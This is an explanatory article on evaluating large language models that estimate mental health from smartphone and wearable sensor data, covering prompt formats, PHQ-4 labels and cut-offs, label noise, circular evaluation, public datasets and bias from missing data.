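# Evaluating large language models that assess mental health from phone and wearable data

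## What the models receive and what they are asked to predict

Passive sensing collects behavioural and bodily data from phones and wearables without asking the person to do anything. A phone can log its location, each unlock and each incoming message, and a watch or wristband adds steps, heart rate and sleep. For more than a decade, researchers have searched these records for signs of depression, anxiety and stress, mostly with statistical models they trained for the purpose. Since about 2024 they have also given the records to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asked for an estimate of the person's mental state. Evaluators compare that estimate with a label, the answer they treat as correct, which usually comes from the person's own replies to a short questionnaire.

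The scarcity of labelled data is a main reason for trying language models here. A conventional model learns from many pairs of sensor records and questionnaire answers, and these pairs are hard to collect, as Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OAK-Mind*. A language model can attempt a prediction without any such pairs because its training text included a lot of writing about sleep, activity and mood. It can also handle data from different sensors. Ji and colleagues ran the same system on 59 daily measurements from one study and 27 from another without matching them up, which was possible because the model receives each measurement as a named item in a text. The model can also write out reasons for its answer, though an evaluator still has to check them against the data.

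### From sensor readings to daily features

The raw data contain many signals, most of them unreadable without processing. One depression study in the review *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress* (2025) used GPS, microphone, light sensor, accelerometer, unlocks, call logs, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, keyboard activity and app use, among others. Software reduces these streams to features, typically one number per day for one kind of behaviour. For example, it works out which place is home from location readings and adds up the hours spent there, and it counts unlocks from the log of screen events.

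Researchers then decide which features to keep. *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) used 77 features per day, including time at home, messages received and the duration of screen unlocks. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from 172 and kept 35 that an earlier project had selected. Ji and colleagues kept a feature only if it was missing on fewer than 30% of the days in the data. These choices limit what any model can find. For example, a model cannot tell a busy lunch hour from a sleepless night using a daily count of unlocks unless night-time unlocks are counted separately.

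### The questionnaire and the window

Studies in this area repeatedly use the PHQ-4 questionnaire. Kroenke, Spitzer and colleagues introduced it in *An ultra-brief screening scale for anxiety and depression* (2009) by joining two existing two-question screeners, and analysed data from 2,149 patients at 15 primary-care clinics in the United States. It asks how often four problems have bothered the person over the past two weeks. Two concern depression (low or hopeless mood, and little interest or pleasure in things) and two concern anxiety (nervousness, and worry that the person cannot control). Each answer is scored 0 ("not at all"), 1 ("several days"), 2 ("more than half the days") or 3 ("nearly every day"). The depression pair (the PHQ-2) and the anxiety pair (the GAD-2) are each scored from 0 to 6, giving a total from 0 to 12. The PHQ-4 is a screening tool, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

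Participants in sensing studies complete the PHQ-4 or a similar survey repeatedly, often weekly, which researchers call ecological momentary assessment. Some surveys are even shorter, such as a single daily rating of stress from 1 to 5. Students in Zhang and colleagues' study instead rated ten feelings each week, including "determined", "alert", "nervous" and "afraid".

The window is the stretch of days that the model receives for one prediction. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each PHQ-4 answer with the 14 days before it, so that the data cover the same two weeks the person was recalling. With weekly surveys, two successive windows from one person share seven days, and so do the two periods the person recalls, so the examples are far from independent.

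### Turning numbers into text

The prompt below is invented, but it follows the usual pattern. It contains four features over 14 days, a missing value, the scale and a question.

```
These are daily records from one person's phone and watch
for the last 14 days, oldest first. "NaN" marks missing data.

Sleep (minutes): 440, 425, 450, 430, 445, 460, 430,
                 410, 380, NaN, 350, 335, 320, 305
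Steps: 8200, 7900, 9100, 8600, 7400, 10300, 6600,
       7000, 6100, 5400, 4800, 4100, 3900, 3700
Time at home (hours): 13, 14, 12, 13, 14, 11, 14,
                      15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19
Phone unlocks: 62, 58, 65, 60, 71, 74, 58,
               70, 77, 81, 88, 92, 95, 99

The PHQ-2 depression score runs from 0 to 6. Higher scores
mean more frequent symptoms. Which score would this person
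report today? Answer with one whole number.
```

This is the daily-sequence form. The same record as averages is much shorter:

```
Averages over the last 14 days: sleep 398 minutes, steps 6650,
time at home 15 hours, phone unlocks 75.
```

The averages look fairly ordinary for the fortnight, but the daily sequence shows a steady first week, then a week in which sleep and steps fall while time at home and phone unlocks rise. The averages would be the same if the order of the days were reversed and the person were recovering.

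As a table, the record looks like this:

| Day | Sleep (min) | Steps | Time at home (h) | Phone unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 8200 | 13 | 62 |
| 2 | 425 | 7900 | 14 | 58 |
| 3 | 450 | 9100 | 12 | 65 |
| 4 | 430 | 8600 | 13 | 60 |
| 5 | 445 | 7400 | 14 | 71 |
| 6 | 460 | 10300 | 11 | 74 |
| 7 | 430 | 6600 | 14 | 58 |
| 8 | 410 | 7000 | 15 | 70 |
| 9 | 380 | 6100 | 16 | 77 |
| 10 | NaN | 5400 | 16 | 81 |
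| 11 | 350 | 4800 | 17 | 88 |
| 12 | 335 | 4100 | 18 | 92 |
| 13 | 320 | 3900 | 18 | 95 |
| 14 | 305 | 3700 | 19 | 99 |

The table holds the same values as the sequence but puts all the values for one day side by side. Feng and colleagues use this layout, after renaming each variable in plain words and adding its unit. They also try a weekly version, which here would reduce the table to two rows of averages: 440 minutes, 8,300 steps, 13 hours and 64 unlocks for the first week, then 350, 5,000, 17 and 86 for the second. Averaging discards daily detail, but it can still help because it removes day-to-day noise, and most of the methods they compared did better with more compact inputs. In *Health-LLM*, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried both averages and daily values and found that the daily values helped some models but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

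Long runs of numbers are hard for language models for several reasons. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and it has no dependable way of computing a mean or a slope across dozens of numbers. Different features come in different units and vary on different scales. The text also grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues wrote each feature as an English phrase with its date and time range, and one week took about 5,000 tokens. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) found that error rose when a plain prompt covered more days of data. That test used Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, so the number of days at which error starts to rise may well be different for current models.

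Fan and colleagues address the problem by having the model first describe the fortnight in words. For the invented record, it might write that sleep and activity were stable for a week and then declined together while the person stayed home more. The same model then predicts the score from that description alone, so it cannot use any information the description leaves out.

A separate network, called an encoder, can also convert the sensor series into the numerical vectors that the language model uses to represent words, without turning the data into text first. The encoder needs its own training, and people cannot read its output.

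The same behaviour can have different causes, whatever format the data are in. Fan and colleagues describe two students who both move less, sleep badly and use their phones late at night, one of whom is withdrawing into depression while the other has exams. They argue that the order and persistence of the changes can help to tell the two apart, which is a reason to preserve the sequence of days. However, the two records might still look the same over a single fortnight.

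### Four prediction tasks

Published systems differ as much in what they predict as in how they predict it, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Suppose the person in the invented record fills in the PHQ-4 on the evening of day 14.

Detecting a present state means assigning the person to a class as of that evening. The model might determine whether the depression score is above a cut-off, or which of several severity bands it falls into. The model receives data from the days leading up to the answer and does not have to predict anything about the future.

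A model can instead estimate the score itself, as in the prompt above. Fan and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 6, separately for depression and anxiety. Evaluators can then measure how far off each prediction is. If the person reports 4, a prediction of 3 is off by one point and a prediction of 0 is off by four, whereas a yes-or-no task may count both as the same mistake.

Detecting change requires two dates. Ji and colleagues give their system a 14-day window before each of two questionnaires, at least 50 days apart, together with the person's answers to the first one. With s₁ and s₂ as the two scores, the label depends on the difference Δ = s₂ − s₁:

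- improved, if Δ < 0
- stable, if Δ = 0
- worsened, if Δ > 0

Someone who moves from 2 to 3 is therefore labeled "worsened", just like someone who moves from 0 to 6. The first score also reveals part of the answer before any sensor data is considered, because a person who started at 0 cannot improve and a person who started at 6 cannot get worse. Ji and colleagues let the model use the first score and, to be fair, also supply it to the methods they compare the model with.

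In forecasting tasks, the model predicts a label from after the end of the data window. Feng and colleagues supply data from days 1 to 7 and ask for the person's PHQ-4 severity class at the end of day 14. Their classes are normal (0–3), mild (4–6), moderate (7–9) and severe (10–12). The standard boundaries are one point lower (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–12), according to the survey analysis *Psychological Distress Mediates the Relationship Between Perceived Social Isolation and Medical vs. Recreational Marijuana Use*. A total of 3 is therefore normal in Feng and colleagues' scheme but mild in the standard one.

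This task is partly detection rather than forecasting, because the PHQ-4 asks about the past two weeks. The answer on day 14 therefore also covers days 1 to 7, and the model has already received data from those days. To test forecasting alone, an evaluator would have to leave at least two weeks between the last day of data and the questionnaire.

### Zero-shot use, examples, training and agents

The invented prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it includes no solved examples and nobody has trained the model on the task. Ji and colleagues describe their system as "zero-training", but although it uses no labels from other people, it does receive the person's own first questionnaire.

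Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples, each a window with its correct score. Kim and colleagues use three. Feng and colleagues choose examples in two ways, taking either the most recent periods or the past periods most similar to the one being assessed. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten students, the average error per feeling, on the scale from 1 to 5, fell from 1.65 points without examples to about 0.75 with ten example weeks. Much of the gain came with the first example, especially for negative feelings. The model may have been learning how sensor data relate to a student's mood, but the pattern fits equally well with it learning only which scores the student usually gives. The study compared few-shot prompts only with prompts without examples, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

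Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples related to the task, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Kim and colleagues adjusted all the parameters in some of their models. In others they used LoRA, a technique that requires less computation. It keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

Fan and colleagues fine-tune by reinforcement learning, which suits their two-step method because no correct summaries exist to learn from. For each training window the model writes several summaries and predicts a score from each. A prediction p earns a reward that depends on its distance from the reported score y:

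r = exp(−(p − y)² / 2σ²)

The reward is 1 when the predicted score matches the questionnaire answer exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by σ. Training then makes summary-and-score pairs more likely if their reward is above their group's average and less likely if it is below. The questionnaire answer therefore shapes the summary too, although nobody has rated the summaries themselves.

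An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly and can act on its output. Wu and colleagues test two kinds that handle long records differently. The first kind runs code. The program loads the person's full record as data tables, the model writes a few lines of Python (for example, to compare this week's sleep with last month's), and the program runs them and returns the result. This cycle repeats up to ten times before the model must answer. The model doesn't have to do arithmetic on numbers it reads in the prompt, but it must write code that works. The second kind retrieves past days. The program stores each day as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, finds the three stored days most similar to the current one and adds only those to the prompt. With the additional history in the longer-window test, the retrieval agent's error fell by about 29%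 on one dataset and 9% on another.

Ji and colleagues' system is also an agent system. It splits one prediction into a chain of prompts to the same model, and it doesn't run code or look up past days. In the first four prompts, the model compares the two windows on sleep, physical activity, mobility and phone use, one per prompt. Each of these prompts includes a short statement of what published research has linked to depression or anxiety. In the fifth, the model weighs the four descriptions against one another. In the last, it estimates the person's new answer to each of the two questionnaire items, adds the answers up and compares the sum with the first score.

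## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Suppose the person in the invented record scores 2 on the PHQ-2 on the evening of day 14, and an interviewer diagnoses major depression the next morning. A model that predicted a score of 2 would be right about the questionnaire. An evaluator who applies the usual PHQ-2 cut-off of 3 would mark a prediction of "depressed" wrong, even though it matches the diagnosis. Evaluators therefore have to choose the label before they calculate accuracy, and their choice limits what anyone can claim from the result.

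| Label | What a correct prediction means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | The model came close to the number the person reported | People use the same scale differently |
| Score above or below a cut-off | The model put the person on the same side of the line as their own answers did | Many people score right next to the line |
| Change in score | The model got the direction of change in the person's answers right | Each label combines the errors of two answers |
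| Expert annotation | The model agreed with a specialist who read the person's records | The specialist may have read the same data as the model |
| Diagnosis by clinical interview | The model agreed with an interviewer on whether the person meets the criteria for a disorder | Interviews are costly, and different types give different results |

Sensing studies mostly take their labels from questionnaires, because a participant can answer four questions on a phone every week, while interviewing hundreds of people that often is impractical. These labels are enough if the model is meant to replace a weekly survey, since the person's own answer is what it should predict. To evaluate a model meant to find people who may need treatment, the evaluator also has to know how often questionnaire results match an interviewer's assessment.

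### How well the questionnaires match interviews

Validation studies describe this agreement with two rates. Recall, which clinical papers call sensitivity, is the share of people with the disorder whom the questionnaire flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it does not flag.

*Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and colleagues, 2020) combined the individual records of 44,318 adults from 100 studies. Everyone had completed the PHQ-2 and a diagnostic interview within the same two weeks, and 10% had major depression. In the studies that used the most thorough type of interview, a cut-off of 3 gave a recall of 72% and a specificity of 85%. With a cut-off of 2, recall rose to 91% and specificity fell to 67%.

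Papers that use the PHQ-2 often cite better accuracy figures. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students*, for example, cites earlier validation work that reported 83% recall and 92% specificity at the same cut-off of 3. An evaluator who relies on those figures will think the label matches a diagnosis more closely than the pooled data suggest.

Different interviews can also give different diagnoses. In a semi-structured interview, an experienced diagnostician can rephrase questions and follow up on answers. A fully structured interview is a fixed script that people without clinical training can read out. The MINI is a short interview whose designers preferred diagnosing too many people to diagnosing too few. Levis and colleagues found that the PHQ-2's recall was 4 to 20 percentage points higher against semi-structured interviews than against fully structured ones,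 depending on the cut-off. A study that reports "clinically diagnosed depression" should therefore name the interview it used.

These rates may not hold for the people in sensing datasets, many of whom are university students. Levis and colleagues excluded participants recruited at schools and universities, and the average age in their data was 49.

The GAD-2 has weaker support. *Screening for anxiety disorders with the GAD-7 and GAD-2* pooled six samples and found 76% recall and 81% specificity for generalised anxiety disorder at a cut-off of 3, but the 95% confidence interval for recall ran from 55% to 89%. Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales*, reported an area under the curve of 0.82 for generalised anxiety disorder and 0.77 for any anxiety disorder. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly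 chosen person with the disorder scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. The included studies differed so much that Aktürk and colleagues advise reading their pooled recall and specificity as "rough averages".

A questionnaire's accuracy also depends on which anxiety disorder it is used to detect. Among 1,467 people in Latvian primary care, *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2* found an area under the curve of 0.77 for generalised anxiety disorder but only 0.69 for social phobia. The two GAD-2 questions ask about nervousness and uncontrollable worry, and someone who mainly fears social situations might score low on both. A model that predicts GAD-2 scores perfectly would miss that person too.

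Kroenke and colleagues found that people with higher PHQ-4 totals had more functional impairment, more days of disability and more healthcare use. *Brief Mental Health Disorder Screening Questionnaires and Use with Public Safety Personnel* also describes a comparison of the severity scores with disability days and physician visits. These results support the total as a measure of distress, but they do not establish that an interviewer would find a severe disorder in someone with a "severe" total.

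In clinical practice, a positive screen is the start of an assessment. According to the PHQ instruction manual, a score of 3 or more on the PHQ-2 or GAD-2 should prompt the longer questionnaire and a clinical interview. A sensing study could improve its labels by also giving the longer questionnaire to people who screen positive. Levis and colleagues counted people as positive only if they scored at least 2 on the PHQ-2 and then at least 10 on the nine-question PHQ-9. Recall was 82% and specificity 87%, and only 43% of participants would have needed the longer form.

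### How a cut-off changes the task

A person can score 2 on the PHQ-2 by answering "several days" to both questions. To score 3 or more, they must answer at least one question with "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". The table applies the rates from Levis and colleagues to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression.

| Cut-off | Depressed people flagged | Other people flagged | All positive labels | Labels that agree with the interview |
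|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 91 | 297 | 388 | 694 |
| 3 or more | 72 | 135 | 207 | 837 |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 nearly halves the number of positive labels. A rule that always answers "negative" would be right for 61% of people with a cut-off of 2 and 79% with a cut-off of 3, so a model with 80% accuracy would look useful in a study that used the lower cut-off but would barely improve on that rule in a study that used the higher one.

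A model that identified exactly the 100 people with major depression would agree with the PHQ-2 label, at a cut-off of 3, for 837 people and would seem to have missed 135 of the 207 positives. The reverse problem arises when a team trains a model to match the questionnaire and then calls it a depression detector. Even if the model reproduced every label, only 72 of the 207 people it flagged would have major depression.

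The share of people with a positive screen who have the disorder falls further when the disorder is rarer. *Prevalence and identification of anxiety disorders in pregnancy* compared the GAD-2 with clinical interviews and found a specificity of 91%. Yet only 26% of the women who scored 3 or more had generalised anxiety disorder, because fewer than 5% of all the women had it.

Severity bands add more lines, and Feng and colleagues draw them one point higher than usual, following an earlier project on the same student data. *Cognitive Reserve as a Protective Factor of Mental Health in Middle-Aged Adults* credits the standard bands to Kroenke and colleagues, and the scoring sheets in TREK Education's *PHQ-4* (2020) and McGill University's *Anxiety & Depression (PHQ-4)* give the same ones. Three totals change class:

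| PHQ-4 total | Standard band | Band in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mild | Normal |
| 6 | Moderate | Mild |
| 9 | Severe | Moderate |

The shift matters most at the severe end, where there are few cases. Feng and colleagues' severe class holds 982 of 24,778 samples, about 4%, and the standard bands would add to it every sample with a total of 9. A model's score on severe cases in this study therefore cannot be compared with one from a study that uses the standard bands.

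Bands on the total score can also conflict with the separate cut-offs for the anxiety and depression pairs. A student who scores 3 on the anxiety pair and 0 on the depression pair screens positive for anxiety, but Feng and colleagues' scheme classes that student as normal. The same scheme classes a student who scores 2 on each pair as mild, although neither screen is positive. An evaluator who has the original scores can repeat the analysis with both sets of bands and with the separate cut-offs to avoid relying on one scheme.

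### Noise in the answers

A one-point change on the PHQ-2 can mean that a person's answer to one question moved from "several days" to "more than half the days". Over the two weeks the questionnaire covers, that could be the difference between having the symptom on seven days and on eight, and few people count the days.

Test-retest reliability measures this noise most directly. People answer the same questions twice, close enough together that their condition is unlikely to have changed, and the correlation between the two sets of scores indicates how repeatable the scores are. Papers on the PHQ-4 more often give Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions agree within one sitting. *Co-occurring health behaviors and mental health outcomes among a large, aging US* cites an alpha of 0.85 for the PHQ-4, 0.81 for the PHQ-2 and 0.82 for the GAD-2. University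 students' answers to the PHQ-2 were less consistent in *Promoting University Students' Mental Health through an Online Multicomponent Intervention*, with an alpha of 0.67 on the first occasion and 0.73 on the second.

*Longitudinal measurement invariance and psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-Four* addresses change more directly. It found that the questions kept the same two-part structure over time among health students in China, so scores from different dates are comparable in principle. But one person's score could still vary by chance from day to day. None of these figures is a test-retest correlation, so a study that uses change as its label would do well to measure one by asking some participants to answer again after a day or two.

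Alpha can serve as a rough substitute in the meantime. With a reliability r, the typical error of a single score is

error = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Assume an SD of 1.5 points on the PHQ-2. An r of 0.81 then gives an error of 0.65 points for one answer. A change involves two answers, so its error is larger by a factor of √2, or about 0.92 points. If nobody's condition had changed, about 95% of the observed changes would lie within 1.8 points of zero. With the students' r of 0.67, the range widens to 2.4 points, and even a two-point change could be noise.

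Ji and colleagues label any non-zero difference on these subscales as improved or worsened. To see how this rule affects a model's score, suppose a person's answer on each of the two dates equals their true score with probability 0.6, and is one point too low or one point too high with probability 0.2 each, independently of the other date.

- If the true score has not changed, both answers carry the same error with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. The label is therefore "stable" only 44% of the time, and it is "improved" or "worsened" 28% of the time each.
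- If the true score has risen by one point, the label is "worsened" with probability 0.72.
- If it has fallen by one point, the label is "improved" with the same probability.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 have not changed, 25 have improved by one point and 25 have worsened by one point. A model that identified every true change correctly would match only 22 + 18 + 18 = 58 labels, an accuracy of 58%. If the changes had been two points instead of one, the same model would match 70 labels.

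Noise of this kind also makes good and bad models look more alike. For a yes-or-no label that is correct with probability q, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

provided that its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. If q is 0.85, a model that is right about 90% of people scores 78%, and one that is right about 80% scores 71%. Ten points of real difference have shrunk to seven, and the evaluator needs more test cases to detect them.

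If the independence assumption fails, a model can score above the apparent ceiling. For example, if someone habitually picks high numbers, a model that has seen their earlier answers can predict that habit. This makes the model better at predicting answers, which may not be what the evaluator wanted to measure.

One partial remedy is to count only changes of two points or more. The evaluator then has to decide what to do with people whose scores changed by one point. Treating them as stable keeps everyone in the test, while dropping them removes the hardest cases and so raises accuracy even though the model is no better. A study that drops them should report how many there were. Averaging several questionnaires around each date would reduce the noise but would mean more work for participants.

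### When the input contains the answer

An evaluation is circular when the model's input includes the label or something close to it. The clearest case would be a prompt that includes today's PHQ-4 total and asks for today's depression score. Published cases are less obvious. One is in *Health-LLM* (Kim et al., 2024), whose prompts Ji et al. still use as a comparison method.

Kim and colleagues tested 12 models, all now several generations old. Seven were built for medicine or biomedicine, such as MedAlpaca and BioMistral, two were smaller general models (Llama 2 and Flan-T5), and the other three were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. The ten tasks came from four public datasets, and some prompts included the person's own ratings.

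| Dataset | People | Tasks | Self-reports in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMData | 16 | Stress, readiness for exercise, fatigue, sleep quality | Mood |
| LifeSnaps | 71 | Stress resilience, sleep disorder | Positive and negative affect, for stress resilience only |
| GLOBEM | 497 | Depression, anxiety | None |
| AW_FB | 49 | Type of activity, calories burned | None |

Without solved examples, no model was clearly the best, and the smaller ones often did as well as GPT-4. Adding a definition of the quantity to predict, details about the user or daily values improved results by up to 23.8%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did better on most tasks with three solved examples combined with step-by-step reasoning. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned MedAlpaca on the four datasets together. They report that the resulting model, HealthAlpaca, did best on eight of the ten tasks, despite being far smaller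 than the commercial models. Training on 15% of the data was enough to beat prompts without examples.

For stress, the larger version of HealthAlpaca had a mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and reported scores) of 0.21. GPT-4's best error was 0.33, and the best conventionally trained model's was 0.39. On depression, the larger HealthAlpaca was again ahead, with an error of 0.24 against 0.49 for the smaller one. On anxiety, the smaller version did better, with an error of 0.46 against 0.95. The larger version's error was also worse than the 0.63 of a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier. The count of eight wins uses the best of several HealthAlpaca versions on each task, so someone who had to pick one version in advance would have done less well.

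The gains also depended on which dataset the model was fine-tuned on. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned MedAlpaca on each dataset separately and tested it on the others. Its depression error was 0.89 before fine-tuning, 0.29 after fine-tuning on GLOBEM, where the depression scores came from, and 1.76 after fine-tuning on PMData.

Circularity is a concern for the stress result. The model receives steps, calories burned, resting heart rate, sleep duration and mood, and must estimate the stress level. Participants in PMData rated both their mood and their stress in the same app. People in a bad mood will often report more stress, so a model could score well by inferring stress from the mood rating and ignoring the watch data. The prompt for stress resilience similarly includes a stress score and the person's ratings of positive and negative feelings.

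Kim and colleagues compared prompts with different kinds of added context, but every version they print for the readiness task includes the mood rating, so we can't tell how much it contributes apart from the sensor data. Their ranking of models on stress may still be fair if every model received the rating, but the low error of 0.21 is not evidence that a wristband can detect stress. This objection does not apply to the depression and anxiety prompts, which contain only steps and sleep.

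Self-reports can also enter an evaluation in other ways. Few-shot examples from the same person include that person's earlier answers. When the task is to predict a change in score, the first score is part of both the input and the label, and someone who scored unusually high by chance will tend to score lower the next time. A model can therefore predict "improved" from a high first score without using the sensor data. Expert annotation can be circular too. In *ProMind-LLM* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the specialists who refined the labels considered the same kinds of self-reports and behaviour data that the model receives.

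The remedy is to run the same model on the same people and labels three times: with sensor data only, with self-reports only, and with both. Any earlier answers in the prompt count as self-reports. Suppose the average errors for stress are 0.80 with sensor data only, 0.50 with self-reports only, and 0.48 with both. A paper that reported only the last figure would make the sensing system look successful. With all three, a reader can see that adding sensor data reduced the error by at most 0.02, a gain so small that it might not appear if the test were repeated. If the errors were instead 0.60, 0.50, and 0.35, the sensor data would clearly add information missing from the self-reports.

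If the annotators looked at sleep and activity data when they judged a case, adding those data to the prompt should bring the model closer to their judgment whether or not the data reflect the person's condition. A closer match therefore does not show that the data help the model assess that condition. To test that, the evaluator needs a label from someone who did not see the model's input, such as an interviewer without access to the sensor records.

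Developers can fairly reply that a real system can use self-reports. An app may ask for a mood rating every morning, and testing it without that rating would underestimate how well it works. Clinicians also combine what people tell them with other evidence. The reply holds if the claim is about the whole system and the results include a version that uses only self-reports. That comparison shows how much the sensors add, which matters because users have to wear a device and share their data to get it.

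The timing of the answers also matters, because the model should receive only what the system would have at the moment of prediction. Ji and colleagues' design meets this requirement because their system receives answers only from the first questionnaire. Using a mood rating from the same moment as the stress rating is harder to justify, because an app that can ask about mood can also ask about stress, which would take the person a few seconds to answer.

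## Choosing datasets and keeping test people out of training

After choosing a label, an evaluator needs records that include it. Most published results come from a handful of public datasets. Each research team discards the records it cannot use and splits the rest into training and test data, so two papers that use the same dataset may report results for different people and different questions.

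### Five public datasets

| Dataset | People and duration | Devices | Labels | Access | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBEM | 497 students at one US university; 10 weeks a year, 2018–2021 | Phone and Fitbit | Weekly PHQ-4 (from the second year), stress and mood; longer questionnaires before and after each study | Training course and signed agreement | Tests on new students and later years |
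| PMData | 16 adults; 5 months | Fitbit watch | Daily self-ratings of stress, fatigue and mood | Open download | Following known people from day to day |
| College Experience | 215 students at Dartmouth College; about four years each, 2017–2022 | Phone | Weekly PHQ-4 and other self-reports | Public release, October 2024 | Long-term change within a person |
| DiversityOne | 782 students in eight countries; 28 days | Phone | Mood every evening | Through the DataScientia project in Trento | Comparing countries |
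| LifeSnaps | 71 adults; more than 4 months | Fitbit watch | Repeated mood reports and longer surveys | Open download | Sleep, stress and mood in daily life |

Three of the five consist entirely of students, and none of the labels in the table comes from a clinical interview.

*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers four studies of undergraduates, one each spring. The studies had 155, 218, 137 and 195 participants, but these 705 enrolments came from only 497 people because students could take part more than once. The third study began just after the first pandemic lockdown, and daily step counts in the last two years were almost half their earlier level. If a model is trained on the earlier years and tested on the last two, the students' way of life therefore differs between training and testing, as well as the year.

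Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in the documentation for the public release, also titled *GLOBEM Dataset*, that students did not answer the PHQ-4 in the first year. They instead derived that year's depression labels from two mood ratings, "depressed" and "nervous", using a rule learned from second-year students who had answered both questionnaires. A model that does well on the first-year labels has therefore partly learned to match this rule. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the rule agreed with the PHQ-4 label 74.5% of the time.

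Ji and colleagues avoided this by using only the last three years. Wu and colleagues used only the first year, and described their label as the PHQ-4 anxiety score with a range of 0 to 3. But according to the release documentation, the first year has no PHQ-4 scores and the anxiety score runs from 0 to 6, so either the year or the name of the label must be wrong. Until this is resolved, the errors in that study can't be reliably compared with errors on the real anxiety score.

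GLOBEM's access terms also affect which models an evaluator can test. PhysioNet, the archive that distributes the data, requires users to sign an agreement. According to PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), this agreement prohibits sharing credentialed data with third parties, including by sending it to a commercial model through an API. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally. It also lists conditions for using cloud services (no data retention, no training on the data and no human review) but does not endorse any service. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the prohibition, so an evaluator would be wise to ask PhysioNet before sending GLOBEM records to a commercial model.

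PMData is easier to obtain but has very few people. Simula's *The PMData Dataset* gives 12 people and three months in its headline, while a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *PMData Dataset*, gives 16 people and five months. Wu and colleagues drew 1,448 test samples from 16 people, about 90 each. That sounds like plenty, but samples from one person resemble each other. If a model's errors on any two samples from the same person have a correlation ρ, then n samples with m per person are worth about

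n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.5, an assumed value, the 1,448 samples are worth about 32. More months of data from the same people would barely help, because the dataset would still represent only 16 people.

College Experience has far more people and a longer record, but the published counts need checking. Feng and colleagues report 24,778 samples from 215 students, with an average of 206 per student. That many samples from 215 students would average only 115 each, while an average of 206 would fit about 120 students. Either the reported average is wrong or some students were left out of the analysis without mention. An evaluator who reuses a dataset can settle such questions by counting the distinct participant codes in the final test file.

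### How filtering changes who is tested

Teams filter records because a conventional model often needs the same features for everyone, and because a window with ten empty days may contain too little data to judge. Each filter also affects which people remain in the dataset.

Ji and colleagues kept a questionnaire only if the 14 days before it had complete sensor data. Under this rule, even a modest rate of missing data can exclude many questionnaires. In GLOBEM, location features are missing 14.5% of the time on average. If they were missing on a random 14.5% of days, only 0.855¹⁴, or 11%, of 14-day windows would be complete. More windows are complete than this because gaps cluster in certain weeks and people, but the complete windows come mainly from people whose devices worked and who kept them charged.

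Their task also required two such questionnaires at least 50 days apart. If both fall in the same GLOBEM study, the second can come no earlier than about day 64, so a student who stopped taking part after two months could not be in the test. The average participant's record lasted 77.5 days. In College Experience, Ji and colleagues kept only iPhone users so that every participant had the same features and the trained comparison models could work properly. After all the filters, 124 people remained in the GLOBEM test set and 40 in the College Experience one, where one person's result changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

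An evaluation can cover a much narrower group than the full dataset. Wu and colleagues list 782 participants in eight countries for DiversityOne, but they evaluated only the students in Mongolia, who answered the daily mood question most often. Nobody could contribute more than 28 samples, so the 1,355 samples used came from at least 49 people. The results describe one country and give more weight to students who answered regularly, so they are not evidence that a model works in all eight countries.

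Research teams sometimes remove participants before releasing a dataset. The GLOBEM team deleted the data of everyone who left a study early. For *GLOBEM*, a companion benchmark on data from two universities, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) also excluded participants who answered fewer than two weekly surveys or had more than 75% of their sensor data missing. Evaluators cannot recover these people's data from the released files.

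To show how each filter changes the sample, the evaluator reports how many people and questionnaires remain after it, along with the share of positive labels. The evaluator can also compare phone systems in GLOBEM, because the release includes a file with each participant's platform.

### Missing data and illness

Sensor data can go missing for reasons unrelated to health. Xu and colleagues mention low batteries, failed transfers and participants who withdrew an app's permission. But a severely depressed person may also stop charging a watch, leave the phone in another room or ignore a survey. The gaps are then related to the label, and removing incomplete records removes some of the people the system is supposed to find.

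One of the example GLOBEM records in Wu and colleagues' paper shows how hard gaps in the data are to interpret. The student walked 11,032 steps on day 10 and only 920 on day 11. Step counts are missing for the last three days and sleep data for the last four, but the phone recorded screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices every day. The student most likely took off the watch on day 11, in which case the 920 steps cover only part of the day and a model that reads them as a collapse in activity is making a mistake. The student might have lost the charger or had a bad week, and the record doesn't show which. A filter that keeps only complete windows would discard this record.

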